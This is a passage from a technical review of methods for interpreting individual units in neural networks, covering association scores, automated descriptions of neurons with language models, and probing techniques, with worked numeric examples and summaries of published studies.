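where the sum runs over the four inner cells of the table. The result is 0.15 bits. The uncertainty about dogs without the unit is 0.29 bits, so the unit removes about half of it. Mutual information does not depend on the direction of the association, so a unit that is active on everything except dogs can score just as high as one that is active only on dogs.

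Finally, the class selectivity index compares the unit's mean activation on images with the concept, μ₁, with its mean on the rest, μ₀:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀) = (0.80 − 0.021)/(0.80 + 0.021) = 0.95

This is the highest of these scores. It would rise to 1 for a unit that is active on five of the dogs and nothing else, even though that unit misses the other 45 dogs.

### Rare concepts and the choice of threshold

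The next table shows how the scores above change when the threshold and the share of images with dogs are varied separately. With a stricter threshold, the unit is active on 25 images, 24 of them with dogs. With a looser one, it is active on 200 images, 49 of them with dogs. The last column uses the original threshold but adds 9,000 images without dogs, assuming that the unit is still active on 2.1% of images without dogs.

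| Score | Original | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold | Rarer dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Overlap | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Binary correlation | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ROC area, on/off | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mutual information, bits | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Selectivity index | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
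| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The threshold that looks best depends on the score. Precision and the selectivity index are highest at the strict threshold, recall and the on/off ROC area at the loose one, and overlap, correlation and mutual information at the original. Calculating the ROC area from the full range of activations avoids having to choose a threshold. Joining the points for the three thresholds with straight lines gives an area of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, even though a third of the images that activate the unit at the original threshold contain no dog.

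When dogs become rarer, precision falls from 0.67 to 0.16, because the unit now has 209 false alarms for its 40 correct responses. Overlap and correlation fall too. Recall, the ROC area and the selectivity index don't change, since their formulas treat images with and without dogs separately. Accuracy rises slightly, but this means little, since always answering "no dog" would be right 99.5% of the time.

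Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several scores on more than 5,000 units in AlexNet. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if at least three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues found that this measure of precision and the selectivity index both gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units had low recall, a high false-alarm rate or both.

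Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection, including informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The dog unit scores 0.78. Informedness is better than looking only at the top images, but it has the same weakness as the ROC area, because it stays at 0.78 when dogs become ten times rarer. The researchers also scored the AlexNet units against ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes. A unit that responds to sharks in general will have many false alarms as a detector of tiger sharks, which may make it look less meaningful than it is.

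### Sanity checks on the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether a score distinguishes the right concept from one that is too narrow or too broad. For a dog unit, "poodle" would be too narrow and "animal" too broad. The paper simulates both mistakes by changing the labels but not the activations. The missing labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. If the original labels suited the unit, the score should fall in both tests.

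The tests covered 18 scores, using real units from image and language networks and simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The simulated units were active on anything from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the real and simulated units in both tests.

For the dog unit, the missing labels test leaves about 25 images labelled, and the unit is active on 20 of them. The extra labels test adds 50 labels, about one of which falls on an image where the unit is active. The table's first three columns of numbers are for the dog unit, with on/off activations, and the next two give the share of real units whose scores fell. Oikarinen and colleagues swap "precision" and "recall" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the activation, so the table gives their results in the terms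 defined above.

| Score | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled | Fell, missing labels | Fell, extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Overlap | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| ROC area | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
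| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Precision can't fall when labels are added, so it can't rule out a concept that is too broad. When labels are removed at random, recall stays the same on average and falls by chance for about half the units. The F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both the test with added labels and the test with removed labels. Spearman correlation failed both. Pearson correlation failed the test with added labels when it was computed from a sample in which half the inputs were among those that activated the unit most strongly, a common shortcut when labelling is expensive. Such a sample makes Pearson correlation behave more like precision, so it often couldn't rule out concepts that were too broad.

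Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit matches its concept perfectly and the concept is present in a share γ of the inputs, removing half the concept's labels lowers the ROC area by only about γ/4, because the unit's new false alarms are few compared with all the inputs labelled as lacking the concept. If γ is 1%, the area falls by 0.0025, which is more than the tolerance of 0.001, so the score passes. If γ is 0.1%, the area falls by only 0.00025 and the score fails. Overlap falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases. A different tolerance would change how rare a concept must be for the score to fail, but a score that barely changes when half the labels are wrong is still a poor measure of association.

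The tests included the difference μ₁ − μ₀, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index, but not the index itself or mutual information as defined above. The difference failed the missing labels test. The index has a similar problem, since it falls only from 0.95 to 0.90 for the dog unit when half the labels are missing. Results for weighted pointwise mutual information, a related score, were inconclusive because they depended on its settings.

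A score can pass both tests and still be poor, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested the scores on units whose correct concept they knew, mainly units in the last layer that stand for a class. They checked whether each score ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, overlap with 0.81, precision with 0.67 and Spearman correlation with only 0.09. Correlation may do better than overlap because it uses the full range of activations. But units in the last layer have one intended meaning, so the order of the scores may be different for units in the middle of a network.

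Overlap is still used, including for combinations of concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses it to compare units with logical combinations such as "water AND NOT river".

### Is an overlap of 0.04 enough?

Freiesleben considers the results in Network Dissection weak evidence that networks store concepts in single units. Even the best units shown in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 0.3, and the paper gives no reason for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04. Only a small fraction of the units in ResNet pass even this cut-off. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while some match many, with as many as 37 for "airplane".

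The cut-off is usually defended as a way to compare networks. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the same cut-off to chest X-rays, also treats comparing models as what matters. This defence justifies the rankings, but it does not justify calling any particular unit a "detector".

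A single IoU cut-off sets very different standards for large and small concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that 42% of the active region lies on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. The highest possible IoU in this case is 0.1, so 0.04 is a stronger association than it sounds. If the concept also covers only 0.5% of the pixels, the same score means that only 8% of the active region lies on the concept, though this is still well above the 0.5% expected by chance.

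Outlining objects is also harder than recognizing them. The airplane unit in VGG-16, unit 150, had an IoU of only 0.09 in the 2020 study. Even the network that supplied the reference outlines, which was built for outlining, had an average IoU of only 0.234 for objects. But when Bau and colleagues used unit 150 to separate the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the other 998, it reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

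That accuracy is impressive for a unit in a network that never had airplane labels, but balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare airplanes are. If the classes are equally large and the unit is wrong equally often on images with and without airplanes, only about 1% of the images above the threshold show an airplane. Gale and colleagues found the same kind of problem in units from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors, along with low recall and high false-alarm rates. So an IoU above 0.04 is evidence that a unit is associated with a concept, but it is not enough to call the unit a detector.

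This defence of low overlaps does not explain why most concepts match no unit, and a stricter cut-off would leave even more of them unmatched. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, units matched 51 of the 335 kinds of object that the reference network could outline, and 22 of 1,452 parts. Some of these gaps are harmless, because many of the "parts" were just the top, bottom, left or right half of an object, and a network that classifies scenes has little reason to learn every object. But the method would also miss any concept that several units represent together, which Zhou and colleagues list among its limitations, so the network may represent many more concepts than the method counts.

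## Describing a unit in words

A score such as IoU can only compare a unit with concepts that somebody has labelled. If a unit responds to vertical rails and no label exists for them, Network Dissection will return the nearest labelled concept, or nothing. Researchers first dealt with this by combining existing labels into longer descriptions. Later they dropped the fixed list of labels and used other networks to generate the descriptions.

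### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula marks a region of each image, as a single label does, so the score is still the IoU. For example, the unit in the earlier IoU calculation scored 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, for "dog". If cats cover another 1,500 pixels and the unit is active on 800 of them, "dog OR cat" has an IoU of 2,800/6,700, or 0.42.

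Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts. There are about 12 billion ways to combine three of those concepts by adding one at a time with AND, OR or AND NOT, which is too many to try. They used beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. This can miss a good formula whose shorter parts score badly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* speed up the search by estimating the highest IoU each candidate could reach and skipping the full calculation if that is too low to get it into the beam.

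The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, unit 106 had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so "sports field" is a better description than "bullring".

Part of the rise in IoU is automatic, because the longer formulas include all the shorter ones. When the IoU is 0.05, adding a concept with OR raises it if more than one in 21 of the added pixels lies in the unit's active region. For a unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels, that is nearly ten times the rate expected by chance, but about 95% of the added pixels can still lie outside the active region.

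Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, although the images did. One unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails. Its formula alone looks like that of a polysemantic unit, so a person had to identify the rails from the images.

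They also examined a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech in either sentence. One unit pushed the network towards "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, which is a poor rule for judging meaning. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated the units with the best-fitting formulas (r = 0.31). In the sentence network it tended to be lower (r = −0.60), probably because units that a short formula describes well follow rules too simple for the task.

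### Matching units to a vocabulary

Logical formulas still need an outline of every concept in every image, and they mainly suit convolutional units, as *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for descriptions of units, points out. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids outlines by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together, so CLIP can estimate how well any text fits any image.

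CLIP-Dissect rates how well each word in a vocabulary fits each image in an unlabelled set. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and chooses the word whose ratings best match those activations. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words, but a researcher can use another vocabulary without labelling anything.

Cosine similarity between ratings and activations worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. A better score was weighted pointwise mutual information:

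score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

Here B is the set of images that activate the unit most, p(t | B) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP gives the word t on those images, and λ is a constant. The second term penalizes words that fit almost any image. Suppose B has two images, and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and "animal" a probability of 0.4 on both. If the words' overall probabilities are 0.02 and 0.2 and λ is 1, "dog" scores log(0.09/0.02) = 1.5 and "animal" scores log(0.16/0.2) = −0.2. The version that worked best replaces the fixed set B with a probability that each image belongs to it, so an image just below the cut-off still counts a little.

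In the last layer of a classifier, each unit stands for a class, so the right description is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close in meaning the descriptions of these units in a ResNet-50 were to the class names, with 1 meaning identical. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN, a captioning network trained on human descriptions of units. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.97 when its vocabulary was the ImageNet class names, so lacking the right word is a serious limitation even for a large vocabulary.

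Units in the middle of a network have no known correct descriptions to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units themselves and found 65.5% of them a good match. They note that the method sometimes chooses a more abstract concept than the unit warrants. CLIP's mistakes about the images can also affect the label.

### Explain, simulate and score

A single word can't express a condition such as "a year that follows the word 'since'". Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2 XL in words and to test the descriptions, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a unit most, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 then wrote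 a short description of what the unit responded to. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the description and other texts, without the activations, and predicted the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The method covered all 307,200 feed-forward units of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower when the model being described was larger. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, though GPT-4 could improve its own by proposing counterexamples and revising the description after seeing the unit's activations on them.

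The low scores could mean that GPT-4 wrote bad descriptions or that most units have no short description. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for directions (weighted mixtures of a layer's units) that were easy to describe. They alternated between writing a description and adjusting the weights to raise its score. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, far above the 0.147 for single units. GPT-4 could evidently write predictive descriptions when given something easy to describe, but the comparison favours the directions because they were chosen for their scores.

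Bills and colleagues also proposed a score based on the network's output. It replaces the unit's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the predicted probabilities of the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the unit's average activation)

The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they are no better than a constant. This score takes much more computation than correlation. The two tended to agree, so the researchers used correlation for most of their results.

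### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose that, out of 50,000 texts, a unit has an activation of 10 on 20 texts about years, 2 on another 980 texts about other things, and 0 on the rest. An explainer that sees only the top 20 texts, which are 0.04% of the data, will write "years". That description fits 2% of the texts that activate the unit, and those texts account for 9% of its total activation.

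Scoring a description on a small sample of the strongest examples and random texts may not reveal the mistake. With five of each, there is a 90% chance that none of the random texts activates the unit. A simulator that predicts 10 for years and 0 otherwise then gets a perfect correlation. If one random text has an activation of 2, the correlation is still 0.99, but over all 50,000 texts it would be 0.58. The 980 weaker activations may matter less to the network than the 20 strong ones, but we can't find out if both the description and the test leave them out.

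The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researcher chooses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, an earlier language model, using four collections of sentences: one of questions from Quora, two from Wikipedia and one from novels. In the Quora collection, the sentences that activated unit 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, they began with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a band signing a contract. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear meaning for the unit, quite different from those suggested by the others.

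Bolukbasi and colleagues then had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a unit most strongly or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns about as often as units did, in 82% of sets.

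A random direction can produce a pattern because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble each other. The direction need not represent what they have in common. The four collections also occupy separate regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The furthest sentences in one collection therefore have little in common with the furthest sentences in another. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see patterns.

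The units in this study were the 768 numbers in BERT's running list for a token that represents the whole sentence, not units in a feed-forward block. Those numbers are no more special than rotated versions of them, so it is unsurprising that random directions did as well as the units. The result for random directions is therefore weak evidence about feed-forward units, but the warning about relying on one collection of texts applies to them too.

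Some associations between BERT's units and words did hold across collections, but most of those found in one collection did not hold in the other three. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs in a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance.

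### Testing descriptions on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best descriptions from Bills and colleagues, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. A sentence that failed to activate the unit counted as a false positive. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the unit, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted the description. Tokens that didn't fit counted as false negatives.

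The units were active on 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of what activated them fitted. One unit, described as responding to days of the week, was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, so a very weak response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. But that does not explain the cases where a unit did not respond at all to something its description named.

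Descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did no better in this test (correlation −0.1), although a correlation is hard to detect when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues explain how a false description can score so well. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The GPT-4 score came from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in 0.1% of texts, there is only a 0.5% chance that the random five will include it and show the error.

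They then tested whether the network used the units as the descriptions implied, by copying a unit's activation from one input into the network while it processed another. If a unit carries the year, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Other tasks involved comparing numbers, converting units of measurement, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals.

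Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one unit had the expected effect. This alone is weak evidence against the descriptions, because other units may carry the same information. They therefore also changed groups of units, choosing them either at random, by the GPT-4 score of the relevant description, or by how well the units' activations correlated with the relevant words. In most tasks, the units chosen by GPT-4 score had about as much effect as the random ones. The units chosen by correlation had far more effect. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The layer contained units relevant to these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

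Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. Over 30% of those from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". One describes a unit as responding to pizza and related food items, which could mean pizza toppings, Italian food or both. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language. That would restore some of the precision of logical formulas, but someone would have to define each concept in advance.

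### Revising a description against the unit

More recent methods revise a description after checking it against the unit. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system in which a language model with vision proposes experiments, generates or edits images, observes the unit's activations and decides what to test next. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with five ImageNet classes that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the best three. For one unit, the description changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" and then to "physical exercise".

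The CoSy benchmark generates images from each description and tests whether they activate the unit more than control images do. On this benchmark, LINE had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 to 0.97 across six combinations of network and training data, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE's loop searches for images that activate the unit strongly, which is close to what the benchmark measures. The area under the ROC curve also does not penalize a description that is too narrow.

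A second test in the same study measured how well each unit's activations on ordinary images correlated with how closely those images fitted its description, as scored by a network similar to CLIP. LINE's average correlations were only 0.03 to 0.08, and an earlier method, Describe-and-Dissect, did slightly better on both networks trained on scenes. The scoring is imperfect, but correlations this low suggest that the descriptions identify something that activates the unit without explaining much of its behaviour.

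*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that one description of a language model's unit may have to cover several concepts. It aims to divide the unit's strongest examples into groups and describe each group separately, though in practice it groups statements about the examples rather than the examples themselves. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the activating texts and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments". An embedding model places similar conditions close together, a clustering algorithm groups them, and one condition from each group becomes the starting description for that group. GPT-4o then revises each description up to five times, writing eight candidates each time and keeping the one with the highest score. A simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B predicts the unit's activations, and the score is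 again the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The tests covered four layers in each of three language models, using the 200 units in each layer that were active most often. The table gives the range of averages across the four layers.

| Model | Descriptions per unit | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
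| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revising the descriptions raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. However, the only baseline scored was NeuronScope without the revision step. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with an earlier method, from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, only by printing both methods' descriptions of five units. The results therefore support revising descriptions but don't establish that splitting them improves prediction.

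Their printed examples also suggest that the number of descriptions is a poor measure of how many concepts a unit responds to. One unit in Llama received six descriptions, all about programming. Two of them concerned the start of a comment, and another mentioned misplaced double braces. The braces are probably the marks that the method puts around activating tokens before showing them to GPT-4o, in which case that description is about the markup rather than the unit. For a different unit, revision narrowed the description from the word "combo" to the pairing of two particular items from a video game, which is more likely to fit a few examples than to describe the unit.

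*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes methods that look only at strong activations, because a unit may have no well-defined function to describe. It argues for verifying that the unit encodes the proposed concept. Weak activations can be ambiguous, so using them does not easily solve the problem.

A description that predicted every activation of a unit would still not explain how the unit affects the output. In OpenAI's example, a unit that responds to full stops could make a capital letter more likely or could help count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) therefore uses two separate prompts to have a language model describe what makes the unit active and which continuations the unit promotes or suppresses. The second prompt relies on a score from −10 to 10 for each possible next token.

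## Concepts carried by several units together

Scoring or describing units one at a time misses any concept that no single unit follows, such as "dog" in the earlier code with units E and F. To find such a concept, researchers look for a combination of units that predicts it, usually with a probe. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to studies from 2015 to 2018, which tested whether a probe could predict properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer.

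### Ranking units by probe weight

A linear probe gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(concept) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped function. For units E and F, weights of 1 and a constant of −1.5 are enough, because the sum is then positive only when both units are on, which happens only for the dog.

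If the probe works, its weights might also show which units carry the concept. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used them this way on networks trained to translate or to predict the next word. They recorded the activations for each word and trained a probe to predict a label, such as the word's part of speech. Training minimized

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

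where xᵢ is a word, lᵢ its correct label and θ all the weights. The first term is high when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The second, called the lasso penalty, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to exactly zero. The third, the ridge penalty, is proportional to the sum of their squares and shrinks large weights the most. The two penalties together are the elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which lowered the accuracy for English parts of speech only from 94.01% to 93.40%.

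They then ranked the units by absolute weight and counted how many it took to reach 25% of a label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units each, the end of a sentence took fewer than ten, and the names of months took only a couple. The month unit they show was not entirely specific to months, since "presidential" was among its ten strongest words.

To test the ranking, they kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked units and set the others to zero. They also trained new probes on the kept units alone. The table gives the accuracy for English parts of speech in the translation network, where a probe on all units reached 93.5%.

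| Units kept | Old probe, top units | Old probe, bottom units | New probe, top units | New probe, bottom units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The old probe depended heavily on the top units, but the new probes did fairly well even with the bottom ones. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the layer, though unevenly. However, labeling each word with its most common part of speech, without using the network, is right 91.6% of the time. The new probe with the top 20% of units did no better, so it may have recognized individual words rather than parts of speech.

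### Why a weight does not measure importance

Suppose units A and B always have identical activations, and the probe needs a combined weight of 2 on them. The predictions are the same however the probe divides the weight, so the penalty decides:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Sum of absolute values (lasso) | Sum of squares (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

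Suppose units A and B are identical and a probe gives them a total weight of 2. A lasso penalty is the same however that weight is divided between them, so the probe may keep either unit and drop the other, although they carry the same information. A ridge penalty splits the weight equally, so each unit gets a weight of 1. Dalvi and colleagues added the ridge term to keep groups of correlated units together. But the equal split also distorts the ranking. A unit C with no copy and a weight of 1.5 ranks above A and B, even though either of them would have had a weight of 2 without the other. Ten identical units would have a weight of only 0.2 each.

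A probe can also give a large weight to a unit that has no association with the concept. Suppose unit G adds 1 to its activation for a dog and 1 for a lawn, while unit H outputs 1 for a lawn and 0 otherwise. If half the photographs with dogs and half of those without have lawns, H is uncorrelated with dogs. But G − H is 1 for every photograph with a dog and 0 for the rest, so an accurate probe gives H as large a weight as G, with the opposite sign. H is useful to the probe because it cancels G's response to lawns.

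### How accuracy grows with the number of units

A researcher can limit how many units a probe uses, rather than interpret its weights. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call this sparse probing. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they applied it to over 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe of size k gives at most k units a non-zero weight, and they measured how its F1 score changes with k.

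Trying every set of units is impractical, since even a layer of 2,000 units has 1.3 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a probe on those units, kept the ones with the largest weights, and retrained it, repeating this to reduce the number of units, k, from 256 to 1. For small k, they also used an algorithm that can prove which set is best.

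Some concepts needed only one unit. For example, some individual units were active almost only in French text, and others almost only in code written in the Go programming language. One unit was not enough for two-word phrases such as "social security". It separated the phrase from others that shared one of its words, but on a larger body of text it also responded to many unrelated phrases.

Adding up three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. For example, suppose each unit outputs 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for some unrelated phrases, so no threshold on a single unit can isolate the phrase. If each unrelated phrase activates only one of the three units, their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. The outputs for different unrelated phrases cannot add up, because only one phrase can end at a given token. Hinton and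 colleagues expected broadly tuned units to work well in this situation.

Accuracy that rises with k does not prove that a concept is spread over units in this way. "Athlete" may need several units because there is one for each sport, and "living female soccer player" may need three because the network has separate units for "living", "female" and "soccer". Checking which units are active together can reveal the first case, since only one sport unit is active for each athlete, but it can't distinguish the second case from a distributed code. Gurnee and colleagues found units that seemed to represent types of athlete, but these responded to words about the sport in general, and the supposed hockey unit was closer to a Canada unit.

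Probes needed fewer units in larger models to detect programming languages and facts about people, while the number changed little for parts of speech and two-word phrases. For some very simple properties of the text, probes needed the fewest units in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may replace one unit for capital letters with separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more units, although each is more specific.

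These results depend on the negative examples as much as a unit's association score does. In one case, a unit for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full data. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score. Sparse probing also shares a weakness with the lasso penalty. If two units carry the same information, the smallest accurate probe needs only one of them, so a researcher has to remove that unit and search again to find the other.

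### Did the probe learn the concept by itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so high accuracy may reflect what it learned in training rather than how the network represents the concept. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always have label 7 and "run" always label 2. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which label goes with which word. They define

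selectivity of the probe = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, which is a different quantity from the selectivity of a unit. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. One that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, and its result is stronger evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with extra layers, at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

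The choice of control is disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels do not behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective method, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, which is enough to determine the word's random label. Low selectivity therefore calls for caution but does not prove that the network lacks the concept.

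*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which is to count the bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. A probe that memorizes needs a longer description, so the score already accounts for memorization.

### Units that hold information and units that the network uses

Even a highly selective probe may read information that the network ignores. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined this in a multilingual version of BERT, using 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages. They treated the 768 numbers in the running list for each word as units, and ranked them in three ways:

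- The linear ranking uses probe weights, as Dalvi and colleagues did.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations follow a bell curve, and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the probe.
- The Probeless ranking needs no probe. It compares each unit's mean activation for words with different values of the attribute, such as singular and plural, and puts the largest difference first.

They tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Accuracy therefore depended too much on the probe to be a good test of the ranking. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, which suggests that some of its accuracy came from memorizing words.

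Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the network used the top units. To change a word from present to past tense, for instance, they shifted each chosen unit k by

αₖ × (mean for past tense − mean for present tense)

with a larger α for units higher in the ranking. The change succeeded if the network's prediction went from, say, "makes" to "made". Predicting "prepared" instead counted as an error but not as a success. The table gives the success rate in the last layer and the number of units shifted, at the point where shifting more units stopped helping.

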